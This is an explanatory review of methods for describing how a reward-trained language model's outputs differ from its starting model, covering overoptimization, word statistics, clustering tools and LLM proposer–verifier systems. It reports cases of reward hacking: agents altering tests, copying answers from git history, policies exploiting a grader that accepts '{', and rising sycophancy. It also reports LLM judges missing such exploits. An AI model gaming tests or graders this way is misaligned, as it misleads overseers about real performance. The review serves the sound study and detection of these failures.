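# Describing in words how a reward-trained language model's outputs differ from its starting model's

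## What is being compared, and what counts as a description?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's preferences. It changes the model's tone, the length and layout of its answers, and how readily it agrees with the user. Developers mostly track these changes with numbers, such as reward scores or benchmark results, which can rise even as the text becomes strange. Researchers have therefore built tools that compare a model's outputs before and after training and describe the differences in plain words, for example "the trained model apologizes more often". To judge such a description, a reader needs to know which two models it compares and what the training between them did.

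### Training against a score

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the method in three steps. Developers first take a pretrained model, which only continues text, and fine-tune it on worked examples until it follows instructions. They then ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any response. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the instruction-following model to produce answers that score well. Researchers call the model being trained in this last step the policy.

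A reward model is usually itself a language model, with an added layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change these chances.

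At each step of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers scoring above the others become more likely. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, used 64 prompts per step and eight answers to each. The reward model usually stays frozen while the policy's answers move steadily away from those it was trained on. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that this drift makes the score a less reliable measure of quality. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality, but hard optimization pushes the policy towards kinds of text that the reward model's training data barely covered, and superficial signs of quality then dominate the score.

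To hold the policy back, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, meaning the model as it stood before the reward training. With π for the policy, π₀ for the starting model, x for a prompt and y for an answer, the training maximizes

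average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL term is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows large when the policy often gives answers that the starting model would almost never give. The weight β sets how strongly training penalises this difference, so with a small β the policy can move far from the starting model for a little extra reward.

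Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is trained too far against a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every checkpoint would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then trained policies against the small models. As a policy trained, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell, and training past that peak is called overoptimization.

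Their results fitted the curve R = d(a − b log d), where R is the large model's score, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants. R peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies trained against them could move further from the starting model before R fell. A KL penalty did not raise the peak in these experiments. It had a similar effect to stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

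Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since studied how much a bigger preference dataset helps. In their theory, and in their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, the best achievable gain in real quality grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies that square root by only 1.4. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training policies, so the exact law may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The result still suggests that even large increases in preference data will delay overoptimization only a little.

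### How a small bonus becomes a habit

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and with it one can calculate how far a given quirk of the reward model will spread. In Lambert's derivation the best possible policy gives each answer the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the starting model with every answer reweighted, and the weight grows exponentially with the reward.

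Suppose that 10% of the starting model's answers contain an apology, and that the reward model scores an apology 2 points higher, independently of everything else in the answer. Each apologetic answer then carries an additional factor of exp(2/β). Everything else about the answers averages out equally on both sides, so the odds of an apology, at first 0.1/0.9 or about 0.11, grow by that same factor. At β = 1 the factor is 7.4, the odds become 0.82, and the share of answers with an apology is 45%. At β = 0.5 the factor is 54.6 and the share is 86%. The same arithmetic gives the other rows here:

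| Share in the starting model | Extra reward | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 45% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 15% | 23% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.7% | 5% | 75% |
| one in a million | 8 | 0.3% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row shows how a policy can seem fine for a long time and then go wrong quickly. An output that the starting model produces one time in a million, but that earns a large bonus, is still rare at β = 1 and becomes the usual answer when β is halved.

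Real properties rarely add a fixed bonus to the score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, using β for what is 1/β here. A yes-or-no property becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the starting model's answers that have it than among those that lack it. This average gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers have some property. Answers without it all score 0, while answers with it score −1 in 95% of cases and 5 in the remaining 5%. The property lowers the score by 0.7 points on average, and under light pressure, at β = 10, its share falls to 9.5%. At β = 1, its share rises to 46%, because the few very high scores now outweigh the rest. A light and a heavy training run against the same reward model can therefore move the same property in opposite directions.

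Actual training only approximates this solution. Some heavily optimized runs, including most of those by Gao and colleagues, use no penalty, and the number of training steps then roughly plays the role of β.

### Overtraining on purpose

Overoptimization is a defect in a product, but it is useful to someone who wants to know what is wrong with a reward model. If a flaw appears in only 0.1% of ordinary answers, a reader will rarely see it and will have no reason to single it out. After heavy training, the same flaw may appear in most answers and be easy to notice.

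Huang and colleagues describe such a case, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Training then drove the policy to apologize persistently, and the run collapsed. Such an apology is an exploit, meaning an output that the reward model scores higher than it deserves. Lambert lists cruder exploits, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a wildly wrong answer.

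Some researchers now overtrain deliberately. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a "Hacker" policy to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model and an "Auditor" to recognize the resulting exploits from the reward model's internal representations.

However, the method does not account for the fact that reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the policy writes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) showed how much this matters in a related setting, where the reward came from language models that accept or reject answers to mathematics problems, and no model trained on preferences was involved. One of these graders accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer to 63% of the problems. Yet before reinforcement learning, the starting model produced "{" or anything else from 14 families of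 such tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and no trick took hold in control runs of 300 steps.

Lyu and colleagues then planted the tricks in the starting model by fine-tuning. In the 12 main runs where exploitation followed, the first trick to spread was always the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the starting model produced it and how often the grader wrongly accepted it. The trick with the highest grader error rate matched the first to spread in only six of these runs. An overtrained policy thus displays the reward model's flaws that its starting model's outputs can trigger, and if a flaw doesn't appear in the policy's outputs, that is weak evidence that the reward model lacks it.

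In the same experiments, policies exploited the grader only on hard problems, where a trick was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so the choice of training prompts partly determines what there is to describe. The exploit can also change during training. In four runs, the more frequent of two planted tricks won at first, but in three of them the other trick, which the grader accepted more readily, had replaced it by step 300. Correct descriptions of an early and a late checkpoint could therefore name different exploits.

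### The choice of starting model

The starting model is often confused with a raw pretrained model. Lambert shows how a raw model differs from a post-trained one by giving both the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, the raw model, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had instruction tuning, RLHF and further training, replies in two sentences and stops. Any description of how these two models differ would start with "answers the question", but instruction tuning alone would largely produce that difference.

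To learn what reward training did, one has to compare the trained model with the model it started from, which is most often instruction-tuned. Gao and colleagues started from models they had fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Huang and colleagues label their baseline "SFT", for supervised fine-tuning, but in their dialogue experiments it is Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Lambert notes that models released as "Instruct" have typically been through substantial RLHF already.

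That earlier training leaves a smaller difference to find. If a starting model already puts bullet points in 95% of its answers and the reward model adds 2 points for them, the share rises by only about four percentage points, to 99.3%, at β = 1. The same bonus raised the share of answers with apologies by 35 percentage points, from a starting share of 10%. Someone reading the outputs would report the apologies and might well miss the equally rewarded bullet points.

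### What a description has to do

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting model, but not how its outputs have changed. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the KL divergence without changing the proxy or gold reward score, and that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. A description of how the outputs differ is a set of hypotheses, each a plain-language claim about one difference, specific enough for somebody to check on single outputs or on pairs of answers to the same prompt.

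"The policy's answers contain an apology more often" counts as a description because we can check it by collecting each model's answers to 500 prompts and counting those that contain an apology. "The policy sounds off" does not count, since two readers would disagree about which answers support it. "The policy hedges more" is a borderline case that needs a rule for comparing two answers that both hedge. If a description is true, we call the change in how often or how strongly the property appears a shift. The same standard applies whether a person, a word-counting program or a language model wrote the description.

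For any hypothesis, we then have to ask whether the difference is real, whether the reward caused it, and whether it is bad. Each question needs its own kind of evidence.

An apparent difference between the models may come from sampling alone. If 10% of both models' answers contain an apology, two batches of 100 answers will typically differ by about four percentage points by chance. Someone who tests 200 properties, with a 5% false alarm rate for each test, should expect about ten false differences even when both samples come from the same model. The obvious remedy is to test each hypothesis on new outputs that were not used to form it.

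A real difference in outputs may have a cause other than reward training. In 2023 the chat versions of Llama 2 and Claude 2.1 refused to explain how to kill a computer process, and critics blamed "too much RLHF". Lambert replies that the refusals reflected deployment settings as well as training. One such setting is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places before the conversation. Two released products can differ in data, instructions and safety filters at the same time.

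Even when reward training is the only difference between the two models, "the reward caused it" can mean either that the reward model scores a property highly or that training increased the property as a side effect. If a reward model gives long answers higher scores, and long answers tend to have headings, training will make headings more common even though a heading by itself does not raise the score. Beigi and colleagues report a similar effect across tasks, in which a policy trained to game coding problems also became more sycophantic without any direct reward for flattery. Experiments that edit one property of a response and score both versions can help tell these cases apart.

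Comparing outputs cannot settle whether a shift is bad, because that depends on the gap between an answer's reward and its quality. Developers want many of the shifts that training produces. Lambert's example of RLHF working as intended is a warm, practical reply to someone panicking about a presentation, where a blunter style would tell them to stop overthinking it. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, quality rose before it fell, so an overtrained policy may show both improvements and exploits of the reward. An apology is appropriate when the model corrects its own mistake but is padding at the top of a recipe. Telling good shifts from bad ones takes human judgment or a substitute, such as Gao and colleagues' large reward model, and a substitute can have its own errors.

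## What do word counts and clustering reveal?

A short program can measure some shifts without a language model as judge. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tracked policies as they trained against reward models and counted how many answers contained a list. In the human preference data, lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so the raters showed no preference for them. In the policies' answers, the share rose to roughly 50%. On a summarizing task, the summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. In some of these runs, a larger reward model's score fell while the training reward kept rising, so the counts describe real overoptimization.

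However, the researchers identified these five changes by hand, not by counting, and then wrote a measure for each, such as a search pattern that matches lists. A measure chosen in advance can miss other problems. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) scored the outputs of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for repeated word sequences, a common sign of reward hacking. The score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training with one reward method and fell to 7.52 with another. Stories from the more repetitive model also had stray symbols in the middle of sentences, and a repetition score hardly changes when such symbols appear only once.

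### Scoring every word

One can count every word in both models' outputs and rank the words by how much their use differs, rather than choosing which words to count in advance. Vocabulary alone is strong evidence of which model wrote a text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to tell different models' answers apart, and shuffling the words in each answer barely lowered its accuracy. Those were separate models, though, and fewer words may distinguish a reward-trained model from its starting model.

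Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compared speeches by Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate and showed that two obvious ways of ranking words by party fail. Subtracting one party's rate from the other's puts very common words at the top, because their rates vary most by chance. In speeches on abortion, "to" came out as strongly Democratic and "the" as strongly Republican. Dividing one party's odds by the other's puts rare words at the top instead. Republicans had 7.4 times the Democrats' odds of using "April", but only 5.4 times their odds of using a form of "baby", which is more informative.

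Monroe and colleagues add some imaginary uses to each count and then divide the difference by its standard error. Let y₁ be the number of times the policy uses a word and n₁ the total number of words it writes, with y₀ and n₀ for the starting model. The imaginary count for the word is a, and A is the sum of these counts over the whole vocabulary. The score is then

δ = log[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − log[(y₀ + a) / (n₀ + A − y₀ − a)]

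z = δ / √(1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₀ + a))

Here δ, the smoothed log-odds difference, measures the size of the shift, and z measures how clearly it stands out from chance. Suppose each model writes a million words, and the policy uses "certainly" 110 times while the starting model uses it 40 times. With a = 10, the counts become 120 and 50. The denominators are almost equal and cancel, so δ is log(120/50), or 0.875. The standard error is √(1/120 + 1/50), or 0.168, and z is about 5.2. If the policy uses another word three times and the starting model never uses it, then with a = 0.5 its δ is 1.95, more than twice as large, but its z is only 1.3, below the usual cutoff of 1.96.

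Monroe and colleagues recommend setting a, the word's imaginary count, in proportion to its frequency in general text. "The" then gets a large imaginary count, so it scores high only if its frequency differs greatly between the samples. They object to deleting common function words, as many analysts do, because this would have removed "her" from a debate about abortion. In a chatbot's outputs, it would remove "I", "you" and "not", which one would want for studying apologies, flattery and refusals.

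The choice of score visibly changes the results on real data. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave two versions of Llama 3.2-3B the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from medical journals and had them write the rest. The Base version produced 2.3 million words and the Instruct version 2.2 million. The Instruct version had received instruction tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model. The comparison therefore covers more than reward training, and neither model was deliberately overoptimized.

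Juzek and Ward ranked words by percentage increase. The last column here applies the z formula to their published rates, with 10 added to each count.

| Word | Base, uses per million | Instruct, uses per million | Increase | Approximate z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% | 8 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% | 11 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% | 12 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% | 4 |
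| theanine | 0.6 | 10.7 | 1,663% | 3 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 1,598% | 11 |

"Radar" and "theanine" (a compound found in tea) rank above "secondly" by percentage but far below it by z, because the Base version's rate of 0.6 amounts to only one or two uses.

Both words still pass the cutoff of 1.96. The formula treats each use of a word as an independent event, but Juzek and Ward found that the uses of "radar" came from a few abstracts about radar, where the Instruct version had picked up the subject and the Base version had not. Counting the answers that contain a word, instead of its total uses, reduces this problem. Testing a whole vocabulary also requires a stricter cutoff, since about 1,000 words in 20,000 would pass this one by chance.

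A high score does not show that people like the word, either. Juzek and Ward had raters choose between two abstracts of equal length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. The raters chose the version with many 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference. When that version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest percentage increase, they chose it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that readers had begun to notice the word and dislike it, but say this needs more data.

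### Longer answers and different subjects

Overoptimized policies often write longer answers, which can make an expression appear in more answers even if the policy uses it no more often per word. Suppose the starting model and the trained model both use an expression once per 1,000 words. It will appear in about 18% of 200-word answers (1 − e^(−0.2)) and about 45% of 600-word answers (1 − e^(−0.6)). If a policy learned only to write three times as much, counting the answers that contain each expression would make it seem to have picked up dozens of verbal habits as well.

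Counting uses per 1,000 words solves this problem but creates another. If both models close every answer with "I hope this helps", the rate falls from 5 per 1,000 words in the short answers to 1.7 in the long ones, even though both models use the phrase once per answer. Reporting both the count and the rate, along with the average answer length, is safer.

*Helping or Herding?* measured copying by the longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its source, in the same order but with gaps allowed. This measure doubled during training, and the paper concluded that the policy copied more. But the summaries also doubled in length, so the measure could have doubled even if the copied proportion of each summary stayed the same.

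Differences in subject matter can mislead in a similar way, so both models should answer the same prompts. Even then, an average may hide a shift that affects only some kinds of text. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had 16 models continue human texts from many genres. They counted 67 grammatical features, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, and combined them into six dimensions of style that the linguist Douglas Biber named in 1988. One dimension runs from narrative to non-narrative writing, and another from "involved" writing, which is informal and interactive, to informational writing. Because the dimensions already have names, a shift along one of them can be described in plain language.

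Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's text-completion mode with its chat version and found the largest shifts on the first two dimensions in fiction, while journalism and academic prose hardly moved. They also found that human writing shifts within a single text, moving 1.5 points on average towards the informational end between the first and second halves. They therefore divided each model's shift by the standard error of this natural variation. Someone comparing a policy with its starting model could likewise first measure how much two batches from the starting model differ.

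None of these scores shows whether a frequent expression is a fault. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the context requires. To call an expression a tic, one has to compare how often it appears with how often it appears in text written for a similar purpose. Their review of eight developers' models up to October 2026 found few comparable measurements for the newest releases.

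### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually full account of one such habit. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked how often it used certain verbal tics. The check included "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had come across them a few times and asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

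Ranking the whole vocabulary could have found "goblin" without this piece of luck, but it would have needed a lot of text. A 175% rise is the same ratio as 110 uses against 40. At that ratio, reaching a z of 5 without any imaginary counts would take about 33 uses from the older model. OpenAI does not give the word's absolute frequency. If the older model used it once per million words, the test would take 33 million words from each model, or about 110,000 answers of 300 words. OpenAI has that much text in its logs, but an outside researcher with answers to 500 prompts would have far too little to detect the rise.

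Mentions of goblins became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then looked at where they appeared. One of the personalities ChatGPT offered, "Nerdy", had instructions that asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere. The playful instructions could explain part of this, but not why mentions had increased from one release to the next.

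OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. Keeping the task the same matters because a request for a fantasy story will produce goblins whatever the reward favours. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets, but this figure doesn't show how much higher. Those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways, so testing the effect of the word alone would require pairs of answers edited to differ only in that word.

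OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, and described a feedback loop that could reinforce it. Developers reuse some outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a rewarded tic can enter the training data of later models. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. A further search identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

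In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 although it never had a Nerdy personality. Someone comparing the two models would have found the increase easily, but might not have found its cause by looking through GPT-5.5's available personalities.

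### Grouping whole answers

Many habits have no characteristic word. To look for them, researchers can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorts texts with similar numbers into clusters, and researchers can compare what share of each model's answers falls in each cluster. Suppose each model writes 5,000 answers, and one cluster holds 600 of the policy's answers (12%) but only 150 of the starting model's (3%). Someone who reads a few answers from that cluster might find that they all end with an offer of further help, a habit nobody had thought to check for.

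Clusters often follow subject matter. If both models answer the same prompts about cooking, tax and programming, an ordinary embedding will tend to produce one cluster for each subject, divided about evenly between the models. Finding differences in behaviour requires an embedding that leaves out most of the subject matter.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, embedded answers using the compressed internal representation of a reward model, which they had trained to discard information that does not help predict which answer people prefer. They then compared each policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from. GPT-4 labelled the policies' answers as normal or reward-hacked. The normal answers lay among the starting model's answers, and the hacked ones lay far outside them. This held for four starting models with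 7 or 8 billion parameters, across 15 datasets.

They measured how far outside an answer lies by its Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

where s is the answer's position, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's answers. The covariance makes a step count for more in a direction where the starting model's answers vary little. Assuming that those answers follow a bell-shaped distribution, one can flag every answer so distant that the starting model would produce its like less than 1% of the time. If the flagged share of the policy's answers climbs well above 1% during training, that is a warning of overoptimization. An earlier version of the method, *InfoRM* (2024), clustered the policy's answers and measured how far each cluster's centre was from the nearest answer by the starting model. That distance jumped when outliers appeared.

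The separation did not appear in the representations of a standard reward model, so the method depends heavily on the choice of embedding. GPT-4 also worked from common patterns of reward hacking, so an unfamiliar exploit might not stand out as clearly. Finally, the method finds unusual answers but does not describe what they have in common.

### Hodoscope

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, remove the subject matter by summarizing each text before embedding it. Their tool compares groups of actions by AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. The groups may be different models on the same benchmark or one model under two conditions. None of the tests compares a policy with its starting model, so they provide only indirect evidence about reward training.

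The tool first splits each agent's record into single actions. A language model summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely purpose. It leaves out file and project names, so reading code in two unrelated programs should produce nearly the same summary. The language model does not judge whether an action is suspicious or how the groups differ.

An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers, and a method called t-SNE places the summaries on a flat map, with similar ones near each other. Hodoscope then estimates how densely each group's actions fill every part of the map. For group g, with K groups in all, the density difference at point p is

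Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] · Σ f_h(p), summed over every other group h

where f is a group's estimated density. With two groups, this is simply one density minus the other. The tool colours a region red where group g is overrepresented, and a reviewer clicks on points there to read the original actions.

Hodoscope can also rank the actions for review. It starts with the action that has the highest density weight, and then repeatedly picks the one with the highest value of

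score(i) = w(Δ_g(xᵢ)) · (distance from xᵢ to the nearest action already picked)

The weight w ranges from 0 to 1 and is larger when group g is more overrepresented. Multiplying by the distance keeps the list from filling with near-copies of one action.

Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on three benchmarks. In one, Commit0, agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. Comparing 15 models, the researchers found a cluster distinctive of MiniMax-M2.5, in which the agent copied the original code from the project's git history, the record of earlier versions. Nobody had reported this flaw. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

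On the other two benchmarks, the tool found problems that were already known. ImpossibleBench sets coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The tool compared GPT-5's actions on those tasks with its actions on the ordinary versions, and the clusters showed GPT-5 changing tests and writing special cases to satisfy them. On SWE-bench, where agents repair software bugs, the tool compared iQuest-Coder-V1, which had been able to find the official repairs in the git history, with four other models.

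To measure the effort saved, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules to identify clear cases of each problem, then counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case. The figures are averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the actions.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
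| No density weighting at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Cheaper language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method cut the reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. The gain was smallest on Commit0, where 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions exploited the history, so a random search would soon find one.

Removing parts of the method gives more mixed evidence about why it works. Comparing the groups, its central idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the rank without the comparison varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 72. On the other two benchmarks, picking whatever the target group did most often, while spreading the picks across the map, worked nearly as well. The summaries mattered most on SWE-bench. Replacing the language models with cheaper ones from 2024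 did little harm.

Zhong and colleagues fitted HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, to the other groups' actions and ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they matched any cluster. On SWE-bench this did worse than random order, even though they used the known answers to choose the best settings. The HDBSCAN ranking puts any action that is unusual for the other groups near the top, even if it occurs only once, whereas Hodoscope favours regions where the target group has many actions and the other groups have few.

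The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge an action from SWE-bench in which the agent used the command "git log" to find the official repair. The judge labeled it "a routine investigation step" and flagged nothing suspicious, but identified the exploit immediately once they described it. This single action is little evidence of how often judges make such mistakes. The command is routine in most software work, so one instance gives little reason to object. On Hodoscope's map, however, 79 of iQuest's 4,006 actions involved "git log" and formed a visible cluster, which gave a reviewer a reason to look more closely.

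However, describing known exploits to a judge can make it miss more cheating. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from the ImpossibleBench clusters to judges' instructions. With false alarms held at 5%, GPT-4.1 caught 44% of the cheating, up from 36%, but GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, caught 58%, down from 86%. They suggest that the examples may have made GPT-5.4-mini focus too much on those particular tricks.

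Hodoscope would predictably miss some behaviours when comparing a policy with its starting model. A habit equally common in both models produces no red region, even if the reward model strongly favours it, and an exploit that appears in only a few answers may not form a cluster. Many red regions will also reflect harmless changes of style. Cost is less of an obstacle, since summarizing and embedding 11,855 long actions cost about $35.

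### Naming a cluster and recognizing a paraphrase

A reader has to name each cluster. Someone who reads ten answers from the cluster with 12% of the policy's outputs might call it "offers further help", while others might call it "ends with a question" or "speaks to the user directly". All three names could fit those ten answers but lead to different predictions about other answers, and the map provides no basis for preferring one. Choosing between them requires testing each name on answers from both inside and outside the cluster.

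Word scores need no separate naming step, because each score already belongs to a word, but they can miss a habit that is spread over many phrases. Suppose a policy apologizes in five different ways, and each phrase rises from 10 to 18 uses per million words. With a million words from each model and no imaginary counts, each phrase has a z of about 1.5, which is below the cutoff. Together, the phrases rise from 50 uses to 90, and z is 3.3. OpenAI had the same difficulty with the words "raccoon" and "pigeon", which it found only after it knew about "goblin".

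Embeddings place many paraphrases close together, but they can also place "I'm sorry for your loss" near "I'm sorry for my mistake". Some researchers now have a language model describe the differences between paired answers, then cluster those descriptions instead of the answers. Without this step, a person has to read the phrases and decide which ones reflect the same habit before adding up the counts.

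## How does a language model propose and test a difference?

A language model can read a few outputs from each of the two models and suggest how they differ. Because a few outputs are weak evidence, a second step checks each suggestion against many more outputs and discards the suggestions that fail. Researchers devised this method in 2022 to compare any two collections of text, and later applied it to language models.

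### Proposing and verifying

R. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 as the proposer in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, so each prompt held five texts from each collection and an unfinished sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". GPT-3 tended to finish the sentence with two claims, such as that one group is more positive while the other is ungrammatical. The researchers cut each completion off at the first comma or full stop to leave a single claim to check.

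Five random texts may not show the difference, so the researchers first trained a small classifier to predict which collection a text came from. For the prompts, they drew ten sets of texts from the 5% with the most confident predictions, ten from the top 20% and ten from the whole collection. They took two completions for each set, which made 60 hypotheses. Texts chosen by the classifier's confidence exaggerate the difference, so the verifier has to measure how common a property really is.

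The verifier was a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It read one text from each collection and answered whether the first was, say, more positive than the second, and then did so again with the order swapped. With V as 1 for yes and 0 for no, s as the hypothesis, and x₁ and x₀ as the two texts, the score for a pair is

½ · (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1)

If the verifier gives the same answer in both orders, its answer doesn't depend on the texts, and the pair scores ½, which is what random guessing would score on average. The average over 400 random pairs estimates how often the hypothesis identifies the right collection. The system reported the five hypotheses with the highest averages.

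The researchers tested it on 54 datasets whose texts people had sorted into two classes and described in words. A test succeeded if any of the five hypotheses matched or came close to a human description. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with no verifier succeeded on 7% of the datasets. Adding the verifier raised this to 31%, and fine-tuning the proposer raised it to 61%. A fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters reached 76%. Those models are long obsolete, but the gain from checking is still instructive, because the weak proposer had often suggested a good description that only the verifier could pick out.

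The system also corrected a mistake in several papers, which had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can recognize subjective writing. It described the difference between the dataset's two classes as movie reviews versus plot summaries, which is how the dataset's makers had built it.

### Stating a goal and scoring validity

Two collections usually differ in many ways, and only some of them interest the user. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, built a system called D5 that adds the user's goal to the prompt. It also requires each hypothesis to be true or false of a single text, as "mentions lack of legroom" is of an airline review. If T(h, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that hypothesis h is true of text x, the validity of h is

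V(h) = average of T(h, x) over collection A − average of T(h, x) over collection B

If 45% of the policy's answers and 10% of the starting model's contain an apology, the description "contains an apology" has a validity of 0.35, the difference between the two proportions. A value near zero means little or no shift, and a negative value means the description fits the starting model's answers more often.

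The standard for T is the average rating from three crowdworkers, who rated each text on a scale from "certainly yes" to "certainly no". Collecting these ratings for 60 hypotheses would have cost too much, so a smaller language model, Flan-T5, estimated T instead. V′ is the score computed from these estimates.

A comparative claim such as "is more detailed" can't be checked against a single text. It has to become "is detailed", and someone must then decide how much detail is enough. Even a simple predicate can be unclear. The researchers ask whether "mentions people" is true of the sentence "I woke up this morning", which mentions one person. D5 also balanced its prompts so that no single word was much more common on one side, which steered the proposer away from differences a word count would find. A tool with this setting could miss a policy's more frequent use of "certainly", so it can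 complement word scores but not replace them.

To measure the benefit of a goal, the researchers generated 300 problems with two planted differences each. In one, collection A might be about sport and in English, while collection B is about art and in French. If the goal is to compare topics, the right answer is "is about sport", and the more obvious difference in language is a distraction. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system gave the right answer at these rates:

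| | Goal stated | Goal not stated |
|---|---|---|
| With checking | 27% | 15% |
| Without checking | 8% | 5% |

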